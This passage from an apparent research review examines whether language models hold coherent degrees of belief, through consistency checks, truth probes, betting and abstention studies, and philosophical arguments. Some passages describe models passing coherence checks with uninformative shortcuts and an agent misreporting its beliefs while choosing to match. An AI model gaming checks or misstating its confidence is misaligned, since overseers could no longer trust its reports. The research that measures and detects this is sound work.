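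Bengio and colleagues specify what J must achieve but give no formula for it, and they leave empirical tests to future work. They argue for accuracy by assuming that the trained predictor approaches Pₙ on the questions people ask, which is much of what an experiment would need to establish. They expect that no real predictor will represent a fully consistent distribution. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under further assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how training selects among them. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

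Computation is another obstacle. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) describes training as removing inconsistency from a probabilistic model, and notes that measuring all the inconsistency is often infeasible. Its method makes the problem manageable by looking at a small part of the model at a time and adjusting only some of the parameters. But a local check can miss a wider contradiction, as in the example of the three job applicants.

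### Passing the checks without knowing more

A model can pass consistency checks without learning anything about the world. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, a forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes several of their checks. The conditional check detects this case, but adding more checks can't solve the general problem.

A forecaster can give coherent answers without any information about whether the events will happen. For example, it could treat logically unrelated questions as tosses of separate fair coins, giving 0.5 to A and to B, 0.25 to "A and B", and 0.75 to "A or B". If it calculates every other answer the same way, it passes all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks and any other test of coherence. It does have to understand how the questions are related.

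Such shortcuts appeared in practice in Dragonevskiy's first training runs, which used the penalty and the questions about facts but not the Brier score. Two of the four runs collapsed. In one form of collapse every probability was 0.5, and in the other the probabilities were extreme and consistent but no longer tracked the truth. Training on facts alongside the penalty, as Pres and colleagues recommend in general terms, was not enough to prevent this. When Dragonevskiy added the Brier score to the statements in the bets, eight of ten later runs were stable.

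The same settings were less reliable for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The profit from negation fell to zero, but one of four runs collapsed, answering only 51.3 percent of factual questions correctly. In a follow-up, Dragonevskiy either halved the weight on the penalty or increased the weight on the Brier score. None of those four runs collapsed, which suggests that the balance between the two weights matters, though there were only two runs for each setting.

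Researchers have also proposed making the checks harder to predict. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing several at random for each question, which would take less computation than using all of them. They also suggest an adversary designed to create checks the model will fail. Andrews similarly proposes a second model that uses earlier results to generate new problems.

Dragonevskiy tested a small neural network as an adversary. It divided its stake among four bets that could exploit a contradiction and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It received the model's probabilities and surface features such as negation words, but not labels showing which bets were genuine. During training, the share it placed on genuine bets rose from about 50 to 75 percent. The model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained with exact calculations. Because the adversary only chose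 from a prepared list, the experiment doesn't show that it could write useful checks itself.

Random and adversarial checks make it harder for a model to learn to pass a few tests without becoming more consistent in general. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model could not easily pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world. That may be true in practice, but even a perfect adversary could not find a Dutch book against the coin-toss forecaster. Only information about the truth can distinguish that forecaster from a good one. This seriously limits the use of consistency checks on forecasts about the distant future, where they are most attractive because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

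A measure of how far answers are from 50 percent can at least expose the simplest shortcuts. Dragonevskiy used

informativeness = 1 − H(p) ÷ H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Informativeness is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9, and 1 for complete certainty. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a median arbitrage profit of only 0.0001 on the main test, but its informativeness was close to 1 on almost every kind of question. Its low profit therefore came partly from extreme answers, like those of the saturated readouts in Matta and colleagues' study. SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real subjects than about fictional ones, as one would expect of a model that is confident only when it has relevant knowledge.

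## Beliefs inferred from hidden states and from choices

A model can learn to give coherent answers that carry no information, so coherence alone is weak evidence of what it believes. Researchers have also looked for beliefs in the model's activations and in its choices, such as which bets it accepts.

### A search based on the negation rule

A probe is a small classifier that turns a model's activations on a statement into a probability that the statement is true. Researchers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed a method that needs no labels. They reasoned that truth, unlike most other features of a text, obeys the negation rule.

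Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No". It then looks for a direction in the space of activations, which amounts to a weighted sum of them, and converts the position along that direction into a probability p. The best direction has the lowest average loss over all pairs:

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

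The first term is the square of the negation gap. The second is the square of the smaller probability.

| p(x+) and p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the second term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by returning 0.5 for everything. But the second term also penalizes intermediate probabilities, even when the model is uncertain. If the model has a credence of 0.7, the loss is still lower for 0.9 and 0.1 than for 0.7 and 0.3, so the probe's output is better suited to sorting statements than to measuring degrees of belief. The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can't determine which end of the direction stands for "true". And because the search favors a small negation gap,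 a small gap in the probe's output doesn't show that the model itself is coherent.

### Other features that fit the rule

A probe could also reach zero loss by giving 1 to every statement with "Yes" and 0 to every statement with "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that contrast-consistent search removes this difference in wording before finding a direction. The most prominent remaining difference between the statements may be something other than knowledge.

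Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. Suppose half the questions are about films. A probe could return 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" on film questions, and the reverse on all the others. Every pair would have a loss of zero, although the probe's output would depend only on the topic and the answer word. A linear probe can do this only if the activations encode that combination of topic and answer, so the proof doesn't show that the search will find such a probe in a given model. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods of this kind found a prominent feature other than knowledge.

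The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also criticized probes trained with labels. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), their diagnosis is that too many structures besides belief satisfy coherence, and that a probe trained only for accuracy can't separate truth from properties that happen to accompany it in a clean set of examples. For instance, "Paris is in France" is both true and common in text. Negation helps separate the two properties, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true but rare. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier type of probe, trained on plain statements, failed on the negations of those statements.

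### Probes on negations and conjunctions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that such failures come more from the language model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

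| Model | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also beat chance on conjunctions and disjunctions, and did better on conjunctions for three topics. When Bao and colleagues gave this model random weights as a control, the AUROC for statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

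The results also depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models and focused on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes would produce this result if they detected whether the city and country match but ignored the word "not".

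Poulis and colleagues found that the probes worked on negations from the middle layers onward, and at layer 25 they worked on conjunctions too. Bao and colleagues had used layers 12 and 13 for the two 8B models, close to where the probes began to work on negations, so some of the failures in the table may be due to the choice of layer.

Even in later layers, the probes did not always generalize. A probe trained on statements that counted cities in a list of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations did contain information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one in some layers. A probe's output therefore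 depends on the prompt, as a token probability does.

None of these results shows that a probe's probabilities obey the negation rule, because AUROC measures only ranking. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to true affirmative statements, 0.8 to false ones, 0.6 to true negations and 0.55 to false ones. Its AUROC is perfect on affirmative statements and negations separately, but its probabilities for a true affirmative statement and its negation add up to 0.9 + 0.55 = 1.45 instead of 1.

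Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested the probabilities themselves in twelve instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using conditionals instead of negations. One probe gives each statement probabilities of being true, false and neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. A second probe does the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P".

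In the three-valued logic they adopt, the conditional "if x, then P" is neither true nor false when x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. It can be true only when P is true, so its probability of being true can't exceed that of P. This differs from ordinary conditional probability, under which rain can be more likely given dark clouds than it is overall. The logic sets four such limits on each pair of statements.

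In every model and subject area, at most 0.21 percent of pairs satisfied all four limits exactly. The violations were usually modest. The median adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent set, averaged over the nine probabilities for a pair, was 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for word definitions. Averaging makes these figures look small, because an adjustment of 0.052 that fell equally on just two of the nine probabilities would change each by 0.11.

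The training labels also help explain why the probabilities were so nearly coherent. Dies and colleagues labelled the conditionals using the same logic, so the labels satisfy the limits exactly. A probe that learned to reproduce them would give nearly coherent probabilities whatever the model believed.

Their test of behavior is better evidence that the probes measure something the model uses. For each statement P that the probe classified as true, they took the other statements x that the probe did not classify as false. P's stability was the share of these for which the probability of "Given x, P" stayed above a threshold. They then paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model's answer about each statement three times. The answer probabilities moved more, on average, for the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and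 subject. The effects were small, though, and the 95 percent interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations.

### Bets and new evidence

If a model has a credence of 0.7 in an event and cares only about its average winnings, it should buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens at any price below $0.70 and sell one at any price above it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using open questions from Metaculus, they measured each model's probability both from its tokens and by asking for a number. Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

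No model bet on the side favored by its own probability in more than 79 percent of cases in any setting. Several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against their own probabilities in most cases. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this, since most of the models bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. Random choice doesn't seem to explain it either, because each model chose sides similarly under the two goals, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90.

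The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, and it might have changed their estimates. A model that starts at 0.7, sees a market at 0.4 and moves partway toward it, to 0.5 for example, should bet less but still bet that the event will happen. Updating on the market's probability therefore explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side. However, a model that adopted the market's probability entirely would have no reason to prefer either side. Pal and colleagues called the market fair in their prompt, which may have encouraged models to adopt its probability.

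They also tested how models respond to evidence, using records from a diabetes study. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements and read the probability of diabetes from its answer token. Then they revealed the remaining measurements, E, and read the probability again. They asked the model how likely E was with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

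If the first probability is 0.4 and E is three times as likely with diabetes as without it, the odds triple from 2/3 to 2, and the probability should become 0.67. A model that answers 0.9 has a squared error of about 0.05 relative to its own earlier answers. The average squared error was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, even though the model had more information.

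These failures are large, but they were measured with only one readout. Pal and colleagues required a one-letter answer because the models often refused to state a number. Instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one token, so a small underlying change in belief can move a token's probability from near 0 to near 1 and produce a large squared error.

### Answering when mistakes are expensive

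A model also makes a choice when it answers a question instead of declining to. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one, and score 0 if they abstained. With a probability c of being right, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if

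c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 when the penalty λ is 1, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions. The models' stated confidence rightly stayed about the same, but so did their willingness to answer, which should have fallen as the penalty rose.

The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, averaged over penalties of at least 10. The last two columns give the average score, scaled by the size of the penalty.

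| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit it | Score from own choices | Score if stated confidence decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The share of choices that fit a model's stated confidence doesn't measure good judgment, because a model that always claimed certainty and always answered would score 100 percent even if all its answers were wrong. The last column is more informative. A simple program that applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence would have scored much better than the models did, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when choosing. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

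A model's choice depends on both its belief and its preferences, so it isn't necessarily better evidence of the belief than the probability the model states. If a model states 0.7 and answers despite a penalty of 10, its credence may be above 0.91, or it may treat the penalty as no more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It may also answer by default, without weighing the penalty. This last explanation is the most plausible here, because the models kept answering whatever the penalty was.

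A model's choices can be more informative when its options are finer-grained. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) let models choose how many fictional coins to stake on a yes-or-no judgment. Judgments with stakes of at least 40,000 coins were about 99 percent accurate, while those with tiny stakes were much less reliable.

### What a choice adds to the stated number

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a test that requires no assumption about what the model wants. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about an outcome, the model's choice can't help predict the outcome once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model states a 30 percent chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 80, the diagnoses contained information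 that the stated probabilities left out.

The researchers ran this test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of a condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained some information that the stated probabilities did not. Adding the choices to the stated probabilities reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 to 6 percent for the others, though the reduction was not statistically clear for all of them.

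Rounding alone could cause such a result, even if the model isn't hiding its opinion. If a model has credences of 0.26 and 0.34 for two patients but writes 30 percent for both, its diagnoses may still reflect the difference. Random variation in the stated number would have the same effect.

Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the stated number is the belief. The paper gives the example of an agent that chooses at random and reports random numbers. It would pass because its choices add no information, but its reports aren't beliefs. The test also couldn't rule out a sophisticated agent that misreported its beliefs and made choices to match. The paper also checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, and found that the models whose numbers agreed best with their choices weren't always the most coherent.

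### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats both statements and choices as noisy signs of a single hidden number, z. The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked about probability and 13 asked for a decision. For decisions, the researchers assumed that

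log-odds of choosing to act = a + b × log-odds of z

with b above zero and separate values of a and b for each prompt. They then estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, z ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. A version with two hidden numbers predicted no better. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of an estimate from all the other answers. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

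The prompts also presented the same decision in three ways. One told the model to act if the probability was at least one third. Another penalized a missed case twice as much as a false alarm, and the last offered a bet that won 2 points or lost 1. Someone maximizing their expected score would use a threshold of one third in all three. Weaker models used different thresholds across the versions, and often required a higher probability before betting. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the most capable model shown in this comparison.

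These results are much more favorable than those on betting and abstention. This is probably partly because the models are newer, but the tasks also differed. Here the models judged facts about patients, players and experiments and could not decline to answer, so a habit of always answering could hurt their results less.

The method can't independently show whether a model's stated probabilities are too high or too low overall. The researchers set the scale of z by assuming that its value equals the model's stated probability on average. If a model's stated probabilities were all too high, z would also be too high, and the decision thresholds would shift accordingly. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is some evidence against such a distortion if the model accepted the payoffs as given.

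A further experiment suggests that a model may not have a single value of z for a case. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a bet made in one conversation can disagree with a probability stated in another because the model reached different conclusions in the two.

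### When the measurements disagree

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.7 for a claim, a probe of its activations returns 0.95, and the model declines a bet that would be favorable at any credence above 0.6. The probe's reading suggests that the activations contain stronger evidence for the claim than the stated probability reflects. Kevin Liu and colleagues (2023), cited by Poulis and colleagues, found that probes were often better calibrated than a model's outputs when those outputs were uncertain.

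But a probe trained on labels may be accurate because the labels showed which patterns go with truth, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out. The language model itself might never use those patterns. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief, especially on plausible falsehoods that people once accepted. To show that a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behavior changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did for stated confidence.

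The declined bet is evidence that the stated number doesn't control this decision, but it could also reflect caution about betting. A pattern over many choices is more useful, because researchers can test which readout predicts it best. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling models that their answers were wrong and recording whether the models defended them. A score of +1 means that a model always defended answers more often when it was more confident in them, and −1 means that it always defended those answers less often.

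On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.64 when Pal and colleagues measured its confidence by sampling frequency and −0.89 when they used token probabilities, so whether the model seems sensible or perverse depends on the measure. Good calibration didn't identify the more consistent measure. Across their comparisons, stated probabilities had a much lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.127 compared with 0.428) but also a lower consistency score (0.361 compared with 0.472).

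Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for such mismatches and think both contribute. The readouts may be poor measures of a confidence that does guide the model, or the model may have no fixed confidence that it uses for every decision. In newer models, z predicts answers well. This favors the first explanation for those models and tasks, because one number would be unlikely to predict so many answers if each came from a separate process. It doesn't show that z corresponds to any particular activation, and no study described here has compared a probe, a stated probability and a series of bets on the same claims.

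## What incoherence implies about a model's beliefs

A sceptic about model beliefs doesn't need probes or bets. The incoherence of the answers already suggests an argument:

1. Degrees of belief are roughly coherent.
2. The model's answers are not.
3. So the answers do not express degrees of belief. Either the model has degrees of belief that its answers fail to express, or it has none.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the model may either have no beliefs or have beliefs that its answers fail to express. In the second case, a better readout might reveal them. To show that the model has no beliefs, the sceptic must also assume that its answers would express any degrees of belief it had.

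### Must beliefs be coherent?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that, for the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, coherence is a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. If someone is sure that seven is larger than two but doubts that two is smaller than or equal to seven, it is hard to say what they believe about the two numbers. If all their opinions were this inconsistent, it would be hard to say that they believed anything.

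Herrmann and Levinstein themselves ask for less. They propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model works like a belief.

| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording a statement doesn't change it |
| Uniformity | It takes the same form across different subjects |
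| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output |

A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, so incoherence weakens the case that it has beliefs, but no particular gap rules them out.

The first premise also depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two views in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Behaviorists derive credences from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility with a unique set of credences. If the preferences are inconsistent, the theorem supplies no credences, so on this view there may be none. Mentalists think credences are real mental states that help cause behavior, and two such states can conflict.

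Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers use the word in the mentalist sense, because these researchers support their claims with stated probabilities and repeated answers rather than consistent choices. Later studies of bets and decisions are closer to the behaviorist view.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, also distinguish having credences from having coherent ones. They argue that a model trained to be truthful is irrational if its credences in a statement and its negation don't add up to one, but it still has credences, just as a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not still has beliefs. On their account, the standards of rationality generally don't apply to a base model, much as they don't apply to a toaster, so incoherence doesn't make it irrational.

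The second premise is false for some models. GPT-5 was far more coherent than people on the election task, and GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and built-up answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average. The premise is more plausible for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities, but these still contained information. Their most probable label matched the reference label on 56.3 percent of Li and colleagues' items, compared with a third for guessing.

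*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a more basic failure, in which probabilities belong to descriptions instead of events. The rules of probability apply to events, so if a model gives one event different probabilities under different descriptions, there is no single number for the rules to constrain. People also respond to descriptions, and someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can reasonably give the same fact about him different probabilities under each name. Such ignorance can't justify inconsistent answers to Li and colleagues' questions, because the prompt states that exactly one of three labels applies.

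### Incoherent beliefs or an unfaithful readout?

Matta and colleagues point out that incoherent probabilities show that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the readout does not accurately reflect them, or both, but do not show which. This conclusion also depends on the questions being related in the way the researcher assumes, which was not always true of the two-hop questions.

A user's sampling settings can make coherent probabilities look incoherent. Keeling and Street recommend sampling at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, because other settings distort the distribution the model learned. Matta and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5. For one-token answers, halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to one. In the invented example below, either Anna or Ben wrote a novel, and its author was born in Norway or Sweden.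 If Ben wrote it, the author was born in Sweden.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna wrote the novel | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Norway, if Anna wrote it | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Product of these two | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Norway, asked directly | 0.64 | 0.76 |

At the lower temperature, the direct answer differs from the product by 0.13, even though the original probabilities are coherent. Nobody knows how large this effect was in Matta and colleagues' data, because their main model reasoned at length before answering.

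Qwen3.8-27B is a useful test of the two hypotheses, because its readouts err in opposite directions. On average, its first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.264 too little, and its stated probabilities to 0.054 too much. Suppose both readouts draw on the same beliefs. Let g be the average negation gap in those beliefs, and let e₁ and e₂ be the average distortions from the two readouts:

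g + e₁ = −0.264

g + e₂ = +0.054

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives e₂ − e₁ = 0.318, whatever g is, so at least one readout must distort the sum by 0.159 or more. But the equations don't determine g, as these possibilities show.

| Gap in the beliefs | First-token distortion | Stated distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| −0.105 | −0.159 | +0.159 |
| −0.264 | 0 | +0.318 |
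| +0.054 | −0.318 | 0 |

Because the signs are opposite, at least one readout must be unfaithful, but Qwen's beliefs may still be incoherent. Li and colleagues are therefore right to attribute the incoherence only partly to the readout.

Other results from the same study are mixed on whether the incoherence is in Qwen's beliefs or comes from how the questions are asked. Measured in log-odds, the first-token gap was largest where Qwen was most confident. Qwen was often sure that a label did not apply, yet did not endorse the statement that it did not apply. This seems to reflect trouble with the form of the question rather than uncertainty about the label. But Qwen's gap was also larger on items where human judges disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.45. A readout that shifted every answer by the same amount would not produce this pattern, so either the distortion depends on the difficulty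 of the item or some of the incoherence is in the beliefs.

Matta and colleagues suggest attributing incoherence to the model's beliefs if a readout's probabilities break the rules of probability but don't change when the question or the answer is reworded. This test would give the wrong result if the readout distorted the probabilities in the same way under every wording. Suppose a model has credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and a readout adds 0.1 to both. It returns 0.7 and 0.5 whatever the wording, so the test wrongly attributes the incoherence to the model's coherent beliefs. In any case, none of the three readouts in their study passed both rewording checks.

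Finding the same contradiction on the same items in several readouts that work differently would be stronger evidence that a model's beliefs are incoherent. Suppose a model wrote 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation, its token probabilities for the two statements also added up to about 1.3, and it bought bets on both at prices close to 0.7 and 0.6. Three separate faults in the readouts would be unlikely to produce the same result.

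Researchers can also test a way of measuring a model's credence on questions where they know the correct probability. GPT-4o correctly stated that an outcome had a 70 percent chance, but chose it in all 200 samples. This is evidence against using its sampling frequencies to measure credence, whatever those frequencies imply about coherence.

### Do models have credences to measure?

Keeling and Street first argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. "The model is 75 percent confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about who directed a film, so it can't be shorthand for the probability of the next token. They also argue that it isn't just a name for a useful number extracted from the model. Researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, and this distinction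 makes sense only if the model has some confidence to report. Many researchers do want honest models, but someone who only wants calibrated numbers for software can talk about "confidence" without assuming that the model has any.

It is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Models can find their way around a space that they know only from text. Credences about its layout would explain this, but statistical patterns in language might too. Probes can detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but the state they detect need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could use those instead. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

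Keeling and Street's third claim is that current measurements may not track credences even if models have them. Suppose we ask a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the probabilities for the first word of its reply are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for other affirmative words, 0.15 for "No", 0.20 for "Probably" and 0.05 for irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning these probabilities into a credence.

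| Rule | Credence |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Probability of all affirmative words | 0.60 |
| Affirmative words ÷ (affirmative + negative words) | 0.80 |

They reject all three. The first rule ignores other ways of saying yes, and the second lets irrelevant words lower the result. The third ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude toward the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 20 percent chance of writing "Probably" with a 60 percent chance of saying yes. Any such rule must also favor one wording of the question over others with the same meaning.

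Hofweber and colleagues agree that raw next-token probabilities are not degrees of belief, since they concern words instead of propositions. But they define a model's credence by applying the third rule to the question "Is it the case that p?" They deliberately leave out hedged replies, because a model that says "I am certain" ought to have a high credence, and researchers can't check whether it does if such replies help determine the credence.

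That is a good reason to distinguish credences from hedges, but the remaining ratio may not measure strength of belief. For example, a model might nearly always output "Probably" when its credence is 0.7. If "Probably" has a probability of 0.98, "Yes" 0.019 and "No" 0.001, the rule returns 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.001) = 0.95.

Later work addresses some of Keeling and Street's doubts. They argued that a single stated probability is unreliable because the model samples it at random. That matters less for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers rarely varied between runs. They also saw no clear mechanism that would make a model's answers reflect its credences. Kumaran and colleagues found part of such a mechanism when they changed Gemma's stated confidence by altering activations from before the request for a rating. But the estimate they altered was about whether Gemma's own answer was right, so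 the finding may not extend to other claims.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs if assuming them predicts its actions well enough. The researchers fitted the relationship between z, their hidden number for each case, and the model's decisions, using two ways of presenting the decision and two subject areas. They then used this fit to predict decisions presented in the third way in the third area. For the most capable models, these predictions had an AUROC close to 1. Their success on kinds of prompt not used in the fit strengthens the case that a single number underlies the answers.

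However, all the prompts for a case concerned the same event, so a model could still have stable z values of 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. The results are therefore evidence that models have something like credences, but they don't show that those credences are coherent. The paper also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that z is a belief.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief imply that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs. This conclusion follows most directly from theories that define belief by its role in everyday explanations of behavior. It may not follow from theories that define belief by the science of human cognition, because the internal workings of language agents are so different from those of humans.

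These arguments concern belief in general, and a model might have beliefs without having precise degrees of belief. Whether it can depends partly on the Lockean thesis, which Dies and colleagues use to connect beliefs with credences, or degrees of belief. The thesis holds that believing something means having a high enough credence in it, so a system without credences would have no beliefs.

### Which models should be coherent?

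Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. For example, someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, whereas merely imagining it involves no mistake.

They argue that nothing inside a base model aims at truth in this way. Training adjusts the model's internal states only to help it predict text. A false but simple picture of the world would serve that purpose if it led to better predictions. People also contradict one another in what they write, so a model that has learned their text well need not be consistent. On this view, incoherence in a base model is not a failure of rationality.

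Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. Connecting the model to a camera or choosing its training text for truthfulness might also change it. Once a model's internal states aim at truth, the usual argument for coherence applies, which is that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback rewards what the raters believe, which may be false.

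Herrmann and Levinstein object to the simpler argument that models can't have beliefs because they only predict words, and their objection also applies to Hofweber and colleagues' claim about base models. A system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet people have beliefs. If the goal of training determined what a model's internal states are for, similar reasoning would seem to imply that people have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that perception and learning give human beliefs their own connection to truth. But learning to predict factual text might do something similar for a model.

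Even a model trained to be truthful first learned from contradictory text, so its incoherent answers may mean that it isn't aiming at truth or that it has modelled its training text well. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control. They report that in a companion study, a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text, which they take as mostly favorable to the idea that rational norms influence models. But a system that only predicted text would show the same pattern, so the result is little evidence that the model aimed at truth.

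### Imprecise, divided or role-played beliefs

A model's answers might also be incoherent because its beliefs aren't single precise numbers. Some philosophers think that weak evidence justifies a range of credences. Suppose a model's credence that a claim is supported ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, so its credence in the negation ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. A readout that returned the top of each range would give 0.7 and 0.6, the incoherent pair in the opening example, while one that returned the bottom would give 0.4 and 0.3. A person with these ranges can avoid a Dutch book by buying a ticket on the claim only below $0.40 and selling one only above $0.70.

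This could explain why Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions, if one tends toward the bottom of the range and the other toward the top. But the range should narrow as the evidence becomes clearer. Jev's negation gap shrank when Jev was confident, while Qwen's first-token gap was about the same at every level of confidence. A more direct test would be to prompt a model for the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, then check whether the other readouts fall near those limits. Without such a test, one could explain almost any pair of answers by assuming a wide enough range.

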